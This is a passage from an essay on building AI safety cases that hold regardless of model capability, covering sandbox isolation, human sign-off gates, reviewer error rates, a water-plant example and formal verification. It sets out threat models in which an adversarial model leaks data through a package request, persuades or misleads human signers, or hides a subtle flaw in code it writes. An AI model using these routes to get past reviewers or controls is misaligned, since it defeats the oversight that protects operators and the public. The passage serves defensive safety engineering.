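Lampson stated a rule that explains many failures of isolation. If a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the second program must also be confined. Otherwise the first program can pass the data to the second, which can leak it.

Suppose an agent runs on a machine with no internet access, but can download software from a server inside the company. The server fetches packages from the internet when it doesn't already have them. If the agent requests a package whose name contains a password, the server may send that name over the internet. The isolation boundary therefore has to include the server as well as the agent. It also has to include log collectors, shared file storage and the service that runs the model. Anthropic's rules for evaluations permit a connection only to that last service.

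The upload flaw in Claude Cowork had this structure, since the approved address belonged to a service that all Anthropic customers shared. Developers can also move programs outside the boundary for convenience. Anthropic originally ran all of Cowork inside the virtual machine, where no component had the authority to grant an exception. But the product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so the company moved out the software that directs the agent and kept only the code the agent runs inside. It also moved out the local connectors, small programs that link the agent to other software, because they were hard to audit and maintain inside the virtual machine. Anthropic considers the first change's effect on security minimal, and it lets administrators decide which connectors to allow. By Lampson's rule, each connector they allow becomes part of the trusted base.

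In Cowork, the filter that Anthropic wrote itself failed, while the established isolation software held. Well-resourced attackers had spent years on the established software before anyone used it for AI agents, and each flaw they revealed led to a repair. Anthropic's filter had no such history, and its task was harder. A hypervisor enforces a general rule, that one machine can't touch another's memory, whereas the filter had to decide which requests to a particular company's service were acceptable. Nobody outside that company could have tested this rule in advance.

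A boundary gives no protection until it is in place, and other custom code has failed during start-up for this reason. Outsiders reported three such vulnerabilities in Claude Code. In the most direct case, the program read a project's settings, which could contain commands, before it asked the user whether to trust the project. Anthropic fixed all three by delaying the unsafe step until after the user agreed. Start-up code is also among the unproved parts of seL4.

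Even long-tested software doesn't pass the replacement test on its record alone. Developers should write as little new code as possible at the boundary and keep it simple enough to verify, because they can't wait ten years for attackers to find its flaws.

### What isolation hides, and what has to come out

Isolation also hides the agent from the people who are supposed to watch it. Companies install endpoint detection software on their computers to look for signs of a break-in. Security teams evaluating Claude Cowork found that this software could not inspect the virtual machine, which appeared as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

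Better engineering can't remove this conflict entirely. If nothing outside depends on what the agent does, the defenders can't monitor it. To watch the agent, they need a channel that carries information out, and the agent can influence what it carries. They could use a one-way link to a separate machine that stores the logs and has no other connection. The agent could still put anything in the logs, but the information would stay on that machine unless a person or another program took it out.

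A system that fully satisfied noninterference would give users the same answer whatever the model computed, so nobody would have a reason to run it. A useful system must release some output from the model, and isolation can at most ensure that nothing else gets out.

The developer can limit what the agent is able to output. Suppose an isolated agent reads 40 invoices and marks each one "pay" or "refuse". Lampson's remedy for leaks through the bill was to let the customer determine the bill in advance. The company can likewise fix the format of the answers and release them all at five o'clock, so that neither the wording nor the timing carries extra information. There are about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible sets of answers, but the company doesn't need to examine each one, because the most expensive is the one that pays every invoice. If the invoices total $12,000, the company can't lose more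 than that through these payments, whichever model it uses.

If the company asks for a ten-page report on its finances instead, it can't do this calculation. Perfect isolation would guarantee that only the report leaves the machine, but it wouldn't control what the report leads people to do, and somebody would still have to decide whether to act on it.

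## Human sign-off before irreversible actions

Some agents do work that can't be restricted to a fixed format, and some of their actions could cause serious harm the first time they are taken. Developers usually make the agent wait for a person to approve those actions. A payments agent might prepare a $40,000 payment for a delivery van, but the money stays in the account until the finance manager signs. The policy that lists the permitted actions can also mark which ones need a signature. The signature requirement only helps if the manager reviews the payment while someone can still stop it.

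### The commit point

The commit point is the last moment when someone can stop or withdraw an action. Suppose the company's bank collects payment orders during the day and sends them at 4 p.m. The manager can cancel the van payment at 3:59, so the commit point is 4 p.m., however early the agent made the request. With instant transfers, the commit point is the moment the company releases the payment, so a manager who reviews them every evening can discover a theft only after the money has gone.

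In software, it is less obvious when an action becomes irreversible. Programmers can normally reverse a merge, which adds a change to the version of the code that everyone on a project uses. But many companies automatically install every merged change on their servers. If a change erases customer records, reversing the merge won't restore them, so at these companies a person has to approve the change before it is merged.

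In a physical process, the commit point can come long before the harm. Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and asks to add the ingredient that starts the reaction in a six-hour batch. The stop button only halts the pumps. Once enough of the ingredient is in the tank, nobody can stop the reaction, so the operator has to decide before the valve opens.

Whether an action can be undone depends on where it happens and which harm is at issue. Deleting a file is permanent on a laptop without backups, but not on a server that keeps copies for 30 days. A sender may be able to withdraw an email from someone's inbox, but can't undo the disclosure once the recipient has read an informant's name in it. A developer therefore has to find the commit point for each harm, the point after which it can't be undone, and require human sign-off before the earliest one.

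### Two claims about a signature

People who say that an agent is safe because a human approves its actions may be making either of two claims. One is that nothing irreversible happens without a signature. Write I for the set of actions that need one, and signed(σ) for the actions that a person has signed when the model sends the outputs σ. The claim is:

executed(σ) ∩ I ⊆ signed(σ) for every σ.

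This argument can hold without any estimate of the model's capability. It requires that every path to an irreversible action goes through the gate, that the gate checks signatures correctly, and that the model can't produce a signature itself. The last premise fails if the manager approves payments by clicking a button on a computer that the model also operates. The premise is much easier to defend if the button is on a separate device, because none of the model's outputs can press it.

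The other claim, that the signer will refuse harmful requests, is about a person but still depends on the model's capability, because the model chooses what that person has to judge. The opponent from the replacement test can write the request, choose when to send it, and make the harm hard to recognise. Whether the signer refuses then depends on how well the opponent can mislead people, or on whether the signer can understand the request at all.

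On its own, the first claim sets H at the worst action a person might be led to approve, which may be no better than having no gate. But it gives a firm limit when nobody is available to sign. If the finance manager goes home at six and the signing device is locked in a drawer, the agent can't make a large payment overnight, whichever model it runs on.

In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Mehta and Agarwal (2026) describe a Microsoft agent that manages cloud systems, and call human review the right boundary for irreversible, high-consequence actions. But if every meaningful action needs approval, they write, "the human is still operating the system one click at a time". Companies therefore have a practical reason, as well as a safety one, to require sign-off for only a few actions.

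### Binding the signature to the action

To support the first claim, the developer has to ensure that the action taken is the one the person signed. In the framework by Podala Narasimha, a gateway suspends the agent's request and shows a person the requester's identity, the reason for the request, its exact arguments, and a preview of what would change. An approval applies only to that request, and it expires.

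In a sound procedure for the van, the gateway would first freeze the request so that the agent can no longer edit it. A display that the agent doesn't control then shows "$40,000 to Hale Motors" and the account number. The manager signs a hash of these details, a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long, that changes if even one digit does. The signature is valid for one payment within, say, ten minutes. The gateway checks the signature and executes the frozen request without going back to the agent for the details.

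If the agent writes the reason for the request, the model can use it to try to persuade the signer. A stricter display would show only facts that the gateway itself recorded.

The hash has to cover everything that determines what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a script called setup.py. The command looks routine, but the person who approves it authorises whatever code is in the file. If the signature covers only the name, the contents can change after the approval. The gateway should hash the file itself and run that exact copy.

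Hashes also bring back a cryptographic assumption. There are more possible requests than 256-bit hashes, so some different requests share one, and an opponent with unlimited computing power could find a harmless request and a harmful one that match. With a good hash function, known methods need about 2¹²⁸ steps to do this, which is out of reach, but a faster method may exist. The gateway can avoid the assumption by storing the whole frozen request where the agent can't write to it and having the manager's device approve that stored copy over a dedicated wire.

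Banks in the European Union already follow much of this procedure. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires a bank that applies the full check to an online payment to tell the payer the amount and the payee. The payer's authentication code is specific to both, any change to either invalidates it, and the bank may accept it only once. The bank must also protect the information on the payer's display from tampering.

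*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes something similar for agents. A person signs a mandate that lists what an agent may do, which actions need fresh approval, and when the mandate expires. For an action that needs fresh approval, the person signs a hash of a record containing the action and a counter that only goes up, so a service can recognise a reused approval.

### What you see is what you sign

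These procedures all depend on the display. "What you see is what you sign" is the principle that a signature should cover exactly what the signer saw. Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the phrase in 1998, according to *What is WYSIWYS?*, published by Cryptomathic, the company where they worked.

The principle cannot be satisfied literally. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, point out that nobody sees the bits they sign. Software displays the bits as words, and different software may display the same bits as different words. They propose a weaker requirement, that what the signer sees and what the recipient later sees must mean the same thing, on any computer and at any time. For an agent, the recipient is the program that carries out the action. The trusted base therefore includes the display software and whatever program turns the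 request into readable text.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 shows what can happen when this requirement fails. Moving the money required at least three signatures, as Rivas, Santos and Sanz report in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025). The signers saw a legitimate transaction on their screens but approved a different one. The loss was about $1.5 billion, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

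The signature requirement held throughout, since the thieves got nothing until enough people had signed, but the claim that the signers would refuse a harmful request was false.

Accounts differ on how far the signers were at fault. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an analyst who said the signers had not verified the full details on their hardware devices. *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, argues that the device displayed the data correctly but people couldn't read it. If that is right, the signers had a second, trustworthy screen and it didn't help, because a display must be legible to its user as well as accurate.

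A reviewer can easily understand a request to pay "$40,000 to Hale Motors", but would still be unsure what a 4,000-line code change does even if every line were displayed accurately.

Sometimes a request is harmful only because of the steps that came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so a display that shows only this step doesn't reveal that the file contains the raw rows.

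### How carefully people check

Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that they paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. Most of what a coding agent requests is probably fine, so even a perfect reviewer might approve nearly as much. Experienced users let the agent act without permission prompts about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more.

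*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review were a factor in 105. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to decide. (Some reports fall into both groups.) Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

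Experiments can measure errors directly, because the researchers know which requests people should refuse. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent requested 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In the group that had to approve or refuse every action, people approved 96 of the 238 requests that went too far, or 40.3%.

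Thirty of the 34 people in that group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was reasonable because the call could do little harm. But 12 of the 34 also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, even though nobody had asked it to.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better display helps people catch malicious requests. Each of 80 volunteers reviewed 12 requests, half of them malicious, using one of four displays. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55.0% of the malicious requests. That fell to 43.3% when the display showed the exact arguments, and to 32.5% when it added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The rate was lowest, at 24.2%, when the display presented the same facts but stated the combined effect in one sentence, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

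Most of that improvement came from showing people more information. The difference between the two most informative displays might be due to chance. Better displays also took longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the best display and 16 with the ordinary prompt, and people using the best display refused slightly more legitimate requests. The study was exploratory, and half the requests its volunteers saw were malicious, so they were probably more alert than a finance manager who sees one malicious request a year.

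### Trusting the machine's advice

Signers may also approve a bad request because they trust the agent's judgement over their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount contradictory information. The strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held responsible for the result.

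Results among doctors vary widely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists showed automation bias in about 7% of cases and were often reluctant to change their first assessment, even when the AI was right. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it may have made the resulting errors worse.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found a much larger effect. The study compared the answers of 46 physicians with and without a language model's advice. The advice raised their average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But physicians who had been right without the model resisted its wrong advice only 64.6% of the time.

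When the model's wrong advice came without a supporting citation, physicians who had the right answer kept it 92% of the time, compared with 35% when it came with one. Physicians also accepted good advice more often when it had a citation (77% versus 34%), so their trust in citations had some basis. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the citation, because answers with citations may have differed in other ways.

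The 35% is still a serious problem for a safety case. These were trained professionals working in their own field, they already had the right answer, and there is no sign that the model was trying to deceive them. A model that was trying to deceive them would supply whatever evidence the signer finds most convincing, and a more capable model would presumably be better at choosing it. A refusal rate measured with honest requests therefore doesn't show how often the same person would refuse a request designed to persuade them.

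### A hundred requests and one reviewer

Even a very good reviewer lets something through if there are enough attempts. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of harmful requests, which is far better than any group in the two experiments on approval prompts. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n harmful requests gets through is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If a reviewer catches 95% of harmful requests, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14.3% for three requests and 99.4% for 100. To keep that chance at about 1% over 100 requests, the reviewer would have to catch 99.99% of them. With the best display in the study by Hossain and colleagues, people caught 75.8%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of three harmful requests succeeds is 56%.

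The calculation assumes that the agent can keep working after a refusal. If the company switches the agent off the first time the reviewer catches a harmful request, the opponent's first attempt must succeed, and the chance of that is only 5%. Few companies would be so strict, since most refusals concern honest mistakes such as a wrong account number. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal.

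It's also doubtful that a reviewer's errors are independent. A reviewer who can't read code may catch every suspicious payment but miss every harmful change to the software. If the 5% that a reviewer misses is all one type of request, an opponent who doesn't know which type has a 5% chance of choosing it, and sending the same type 100 times doesn't improve the odds. An opponent who knows the type will succeed on the first attempt. Fatigue also links errors, because a reviewer who has just read 60 requests is more likely to miss both the 61st and the 62nd.

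The 95% catch rate assumes something about the model's capability, because somebody measured or guessed it for requests of a certain difficulty. The same reviewer would catch a smaller share of harmful requests from a model that writes more convincing ones or hides the harm across more steps. In the replacement test, the opponent always sends the request that this reviewer is most likely to approve, and nobody has a catch rate for that request.

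### Which repairs hold for every model?

The company can take the judgement out of signing by approving only what a fixed procedure can check. For the van payment, a clerk compares the amount and account number with a purchase order that the manager signed before the agent was involved, and refuses if anything differs. The clerk doesn't read the agent's reasons, so the agent can't use them to persuade the clerk. For whatever the procedure checks, the safety argument again holds regardless of the agent's capability, provided the clerk follows the procedure and the agent can't alter the purchase order. People misread digits, and an opponent would choose an account number that looks like the right one, so a simple program should make the comparison.

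A clerk is still useful for checks that need the outside world, such as phoning the dealer on a number from the company's own records or looking at whether a valve is closed. Software can replace the clerk's signature for the other checks. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes accepting certain actions only if they come with a machine-checkable certificate that they satisfy a formal specification. The certificates rely on cryptographic assumptions, which belong in the safety case. Somebody also has to write the specification, which can't include judgments such as whether a payment is a good idea.

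Fixed checks can also block too much. In the auditor example, the monitor built by Hossain and colleagues records which data each file came from, and a new file inherits the history of everything that went into it. If that record were complete, a rule against sending any file derived from raw invoice rows would catch report.csv whatever the model did. But the rule would also block the summary totals, which come from the same rows. The company could have a small trusted program add up the rows and let only that program's output leave.

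The guarantee does not hold for the actual monitor, which makes finer distinctions. It detected 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but 75% under attacks adapted to it.

**A second signer.** If two reviewers each catch 95% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, both miss one request in 400. The chance that at least one of 100 harmful requests gets through falls from 99.4% with one reviewer to 22% with two. The errors of Bybit's signers were hardly independent, since the same false information misled all of them. Two managers who read the same summary from the same agent may also do little better than one. They have a better chance if they use different displays and one of them checks the facts without seeing the agent's explanation. The gate can guarantee two signatures for any model, which protects the company against one dishonest manager. A second signer can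 also make it more likely that someone notices the harm, but the gate can't guarantee that either will.

A compulsory delay moves the commit point to the next day, whatever the model. A gate with its own clock can hold every large payment for 24 hours after the signature. This gives the manager time to reconsider, and a supplier whose invoice has been forged might call. But the delay only prevents a payment if someone cancels it, which again depends on whether they notice a problem. The delay is most useful with a fixed procedure, such as letting the payment lapse unless the clerk has phoned the dealer in the meantime, though the guarantee then comes from the phone call.

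**A cap on requests.** If the gate forwards at most three requests a day, the daily risk in the earlier reviewer calculation is at most 14.3%, though that figure still relies on the 95%. If the gate also refuses any payment above $50,000, the requests can cost at most $150,000 a day, even if the manager signs everything. This second limit follows the same reasoning as the token-bucket bound, and it holds regardless of model capability because it doesn't depend on the manager at all. The cap gives no protection against an action that would be catastrophic even once.

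Yan's results suggest that we can't rely on people to read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. Another group in that study first wrote its own rules for what the agent could always do, never do, or do only after asking. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet their block rate for out-of-scope actions was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope requests they received. A "never" rule would have stopped those requests without any further decision.

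Letting reversible actions through without a signature greatly reduces the number of decisions people have to make, whatever effect it has on their attention. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox where it could write files in its own workspace but had no network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%.

A sandbox limits where damage can occur, but an agent can still ruin the files inside it. To make those actions reversible, the company has to keep copies somewhere the agent can't reach. If the server saves every version for 30 days and has no command for deleting them early, the company can recover any file the agent deletes for 30 days after the deletion, however capable the agent is. Whether somebody notices the missing file in time may still depend on the agent's capability, since an agent working against the company would delete a file that nobody opens until the annual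 audit. A monthly comparison of the file list with the saved copies, run by a program the agent can't influence, would mostly solve this problem.

When an action can't be reversed, limiting the amount at stake can serve the same purpose. The European Commission lets banks skip the full check for an online payment of up to €30, as long as the payer's earlier payments since the last check total no more than €100, or number no more than five. Read literally, the rule doesn't count the new payment toward these limits, so this exemption allows at most €130 under the first condition and €180 under the second. A thief can't increase these amounts by being clever, although the regulation has other exemptions, including one for payees the customer has marked as trusted.

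These repairs don't cover actions that are irreversible, severe and too complicated for any fixed check, such as installing 4,000 lines of new code in the system that controls a chemical plant. An expert reviewer is worth having for such actions and may well catch a flaw, but a safety case that relies on the reviewer has to list that reliance as an assumption about model capability. The alternative is to forbid the action, as in Podala Narasimha's framework, where agents can't delete anything in production systems even with a person's approval.

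## A safety case built only from such claims

Permissions, rate limits, isolation and human sign-off can together support a complete safety case if the agent's job is narrow enough. Suppose an AI agent at a town's water plant uses weather forecasts, river data and past demand to set a target for the residual, which is the chlorine still in the water when it leaves the plant. A separate controller reads the residual from a sensor and adjusts the dosing pump to bring it to the target.

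The controller accepts targets only between 0.5 and 2.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L), and it moves towards a new target by at most 0.1 mg/L an hour. The link from the agent to the controller carries only targets. Only an operator at the plant's control panel can choose a level outside the range or make a faster change.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, recommend starting a safety case from the hazards. They complain that work on AI tends to start from a finished model and argue that tests found nothing wrong with it. Planes are safe, they point out, because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because the test planes did not crash.

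At the water plant, the main hazards are too little chlorine and too much. With too little, germs can survive to the tap. *§ 141.72 Disinfection*, a US federal rule, forbids a plant that uses river or lake water from letting the chlorine residual entering the pipes stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours. Too much chlorine irritates the eyes, nose and stomach, and the *Table of Regulated Drinking Water Contaminants* from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives a maximum of 4.0 mg/L. The controller's range lies between these limits.

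### Why no output leaves the range

Write x(t) for the level the controller is aiming for at time t, and suppose that it starts at 1.0 mg/L. The claim is:

0.5 ≤ x(t) ≤ 2.0 for every σ and every t.

If the agent requests a level inside the range, x moves towards it from another permitted value without leaving the range. The controller ignores any other request. Therefore, no request can be the first to take x outside the range, however many the agent sends.

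The rate limit means that between any two times s and t,

|x(t) − x(s)| ≤ 0.1 × |t − s|,

with time in hours. Moving from 1.0 to 2.0 therefore takes at least ten hours, which gives the staff time to notice an unexpected rise. The limit has to apply to the movement itself. If the controller instead allowed one jump of 0.1 in each clock hour, an agent could jump at 12:59, at 1:00 and then on every hour, and finish in eight hours and one minute.

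So far this covers only the controller's target. If the sensor can be off by up to 0.1 mg/L and the controller can miss its target by up to another 0.1, the water leaves the plant at between 0.3 and 2.2 mg/L, still within the legal limits. A sensor stuck at zero would be much worse, because the controller would keep adding chlorine. The plant can guard against this by using a dosing pump too small to raise the chlorine above 4 mg/L, even at the lowest flow.

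Staying in the range doesn't guarantee safe water either. The federal rule separately requires treatment to remove or inactivate 99.9% of *Giardia* cysts and 99.99% of viruses. How well chlorine does this depends on its concentration and how long the water stays in contact with it. An opponent who held the level at 0.5 mg/L all year might meet the minimum residual and still leave too many germs alive. An engineer therefore has to calculate whether 0.5 mg/L is enough at the plant's shortest contact time and coldest water temperature, and raise the bottom of the range if it isn't.

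The rate limit also has a drawback. If a storm washes sewage into the river, the plant may need more chlorine within minutes, and the operator will have to add it.

### The premise list

The premise list is the table in a safety case that states each assumption, who vouches for it, and whether a more capable model could make it false. For the water plant it might look like this:

| Premise | Evidence | Who vouches for it | Could a more capable model make it false? |
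|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor: its readings are within 0.1 mg/L of the true residual | Daily comparison with a sample tested by hand | Laboratory technician | No, if the agent has no connection to the sensor |
| Controller code: it enforces the range and the rate | A proof, or a test of every possible input | Control engineer | No, if the check covers every input; yes, if it covers a sample |
| Wiring: the link is the agent's only path to the plant | A dated inspection | Maintenance manager | No, unless somebody adds a connection |
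| Operator: overrides follow laboratory results | A written procedure and the panel's log | Shift supervisor | Yes, if the agent can influence what the operator believes |
| Regulation: the legal limits are current, and 0.5 mg/L disinfects the water at this plant | The legal text and the engineer's calculation | Compliance officer | No |

The builders can make the premise about the controller easier to support by restricting what the link can carry. Four on/off wires can carry 16 patterns, exactly one for each level from 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L in steps of 0.1. With this encoding, the agent cannot express a request for 5.0 mg/L, and the engineer can test every pattern.

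The evidence must also be about the controller actually in the plant. For formal verification, Lee and colleagues tell reviewers to check how well the verified model matches the implemented system and whether they can trace its assumptions.

The premise about the operator contains a hidden estimate of capability. The link carries no text, but if the agent also writes the shift reports, it could use them to persuade the operator that the laboratory is wrong. Even without the reports, the opponent could hold the level at 0.5 for weeks until a worried operator turned it up by hand, perhaps too far. A mechanical stop that prevents the panel from going above 3.5 mg/L would protect against this, because the upper limit would no longer depend on the operator's judgement.

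No output from the agent can change the law, but Congress or EPA can, so the safety case should record the regulation's date as well as its owner. EPA archived its table in January 2017, so the compliance officer should confirm the 4.0 mg/L figure in the current regulations.

### The same method on a coding agent

Suppose an agent works on a company's software. It runs in a sealed environment, can write only to its own copy of the code, and can propose at most three changes a day, each up to 400 lines. A person must sign every change before the company merges it. Given suitable premises about the trusted base, all these limits hold for any model.

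Once the company merges a change, its servers run the new code with access to the customer database, the payment system and the internet, so the developer has to count whatever that code does as part of the harm. The water agent outputs a number that the controller can use in only one way, whereas the coding agent is allowed to output a program, and 400 lines is enough to do almost anything the servers have permission to do.

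None of the limits helps much with this. The rate limit gives H = 3h for one day, but h, the most harm one change can do, can be as large as the most harm anyone could do with the servers' rights. The sealed environment restricts the agent but not a program that has left the environment. The signature guarantees that a person approved the change, but that person may not have understood it. A developer therefore can't honestly enter a value for H in the premise list.

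The company can restore a ceiling by treating the merged program as another model output and restricting it too. If the program only formats invoices, the servers can run it without network access and let it write only to a folder of finished invoices. H is then the most harm a wrong invoice can do. This doesn't work for software that needs broad permissions, such as the program that installs updates on every server. The same problem arises with any output that another system will carry out, including instructions for a second agent.

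Another way out is to refuse any program that doesn't come with a proof that it does nothing forbidden.

### When limits fail together

A safety case with several premises is weaker than any one of them. If each of the five premises at the water plant has a 1% chance of being false in a given year, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 5%, but no higher, whether or not the failures are related.

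Backup limits can reduce the risk. The federal rule requires plants that don't filter their water to have either backup equipment or a valve that automatically stops delivery when the residual falls below 0.2 mg/L. If the state decides that cutting off the water would endanger health or hamper firefighting, the plant must use backup equipment. If the controller and the valve each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing that year would be one in a million. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that if two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, the combined rate is at most 1/n².

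But suppose one in ten of the controller's failures comes from a faulty sensor, and the valve relies on the same sensor. The probability that both fail together is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times what it would be if the failures were independent. Engineers call a shared fault like this a common cause. A second sensor would remove it, unless both sensors share a power supply.

People can also be a common cause of failure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that an administrator may write a policy that is too permissive and a developer may introduce a bug into the monitor. If one administrator sets up both the controller and the valve, a single misunderstanding or stolen password can disable both.

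Multiplying failure rates makes sense only for failures that the model can't cause. If the controller and the valve run the same software library, a model that finds a flaw in it can defeat both. Different designs would make this harder, but how much harder depends on the model, so putting a number on it requires estimating the model's capability.

Copies of one agent also tend to fail together. Suppose fifty towns use the same agent, and each copy has a 1% chance of misreading the forecast on a given day. If the errors were independent, the chance of all fifty copies misreading it on the same day would be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If the copies are identical and receive the same forecast, that chance may be close to 1%. Every plant would stay within its range, but if all fifty went to 2.0 mg/L in the same week, their supplier might run out of chlorine. No single plant's safety case covers this, so someone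 has to calculate H for the whole group, assuming that every copy takes its most harmful action at the same time.

### Exceptions that pile up

A case that is sound on the first day can weaken without anybody deciding to weaken it. After a storm, the engineer raises the rate limit from 0.1 to 0.5 mg/L an hour and forgets to lower it. The next summer, heat makes chlorine break down faster in the pipes, so the manager raises the top of the range to 3.0. Then a contractor adds a network connection to update the controller from home.

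Each change looks reasonable compared with the previous day's settings. Together they let the agent go from 1.0 to 3.0 mg/L in four hours, and the new connection may let it rewrite the controller. This gradual loosening is called policy drift. Expiry dates help, as they do for spending limits, but several exceptions active at the same time can still be unsafe together.

Whoever approves an exception should therefore compare the resulting settings with the safety case, not with the previous settings. Ten exceptions that can each be on or off allow 1,024 combinations. If each exception only widens what the agent may do, the reviewer need only check the combination with all ten on, because it permits everything that every other combination permits. A small program that the agent cannot access can also compare the live settings with the signed ones every night.

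Feakins and colleagues describe a safety case as a document that people maintain from the start of development until the system is retired. A practical rule for the water plant would be that the agent's permission lapses whenever the list of premises no longer matches the plant.

### Enforcement code written by the model

Many developers now have a model write or review their code, including the code that enforces limits. Suppose the model that runs the water agent also wrote the controller. Under the replacement test, the opponent would then write the controller, and would make it pass every ordinary test but fail on a single input.

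Such a flaw can look like an honest mistake. Most programming languages have a value that means "not a number", which is neither above 2.0 nor below 0.5. A controller that rejects targets above 2.0 or below 0.5 will therefore accept it, and the effect depends on the rest of the code. Programmers also make this mistake by accident, so a reviewer who found it would have no reason to suspect that it was deliberate.

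To rely on the controller, the plant's operators now have to argue that the model didn't try to hide a flaw, which is a trustworthiness argument, or that it couldn't have hidden one from the reviewers, which is an inability argument. Either way, the safety case again contains a premise about the model. Having a second model review the code may catch more flaws, but the safety case then also needs an estimate of what the second model can find.

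For a very small controller, people can write the code themselves or test every input. For anything larger, the best option is a machine-checked proof. The model can write both the code and the proof, and a small checker that the model didn't write verifies every step. A sound checker rejects any invalid proof, no matter how capable the model is.

Until recently this took too much expert labour for most projects. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a specialist in formal methods describes using AI agents on consumer subscriptions to build a complete system in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. Each layer has a stated grade of verification. The author concludes that machine verification is now worth the effort because it makes code written at AI speed usable, but doesn't claim that other people would get the same results. *AI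 Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also predicts that coding agents will make verification practical for much more infrastructure, but cautions that verification can't remove every risk.

The checker confirms only that the code meets its specification, so people still have to make sure the specification is right. If an adversarial model translates "keep the water safe" into mathematics, it can choose a translation that permits unsafe actions. Honest models also struggle with this step. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that translations from ordinary language into formal specifications usually follow the rules of the formal language but often get the meaning wrong. People will trust a valid proof even when it proves the wrong statement, so such a proof may be worse than none.

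### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to extend such proofs from software to the world outside it. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. In a capability-independent claim, the world model belongs to the premises A, and the specification sets H.

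The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues require the specification to reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should overestimate what might happen. They argue that tests alone can't provide this assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

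Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a bolder version of the argument in 2023. They reasoned that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, and they wanted hardware that runs only programs that come with a proof that they obey the rules.

Nobody knows how to prove much about the inside of a large language model. Omohundro instead proposes a gatekeeper, a reference monitor that permits an action only if the model submits a proof that the action meets the specification. The gatekeeper only has to check the proof, which is far easier than finding it.

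At the water plant, a gatekeeper could replace the fixed range and rate. In a storm, the agent might propose raising the chlorine target from 1.0 to 2.5 mg/L in half an hour and attach a proof that no household would receive water above 4.0 mg/L. The plant would respond faster, but its safety would depend on equations for the flow, the temperature and the breakdown of chlorine in every pipe, which the original controller doesn't need to keep its target in range.

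### Can anyone prove things about the physical world?

In a detailed 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the harms people fear happen in a world that nobody can describe exactly. Engineers verified some of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, for example, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. Dickson also doubts that anyone can measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He argues that to prove a new virus is harmless, researchers would have to simulate a human body in detail for years, but in 2022 they could barely simulate a single simple cell for 20 minutes.

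Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British programme that funds this research, replied that Dickson's standard was too strict. He said the approach needs only a calculable upper limit on the failure rate, not a rate of zero.

Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, adds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be useful without being precise. A model that gives only an upper bound of 50 degrees for a temperature can be correct even if nobody can predict the temperature itself. If the real system starts to deviate from the model, a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup. In the water plant, likewise, nobody has to predict the exact residual to show that it stays below 4.0.

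The argument about DNA synthesis shows how much depends on the specification. Dickson reads the proposal as requiring a prediction of which sequences are dangerous. Omohundro says he and Tegmark meant something simpler, a synthesis machine that refuses any sequence not on a list approved by a biosafety board. This default-deny authorization still depends on the board's judgement and on nobody tampering with the machine, but it doesn't require simulating a human body.

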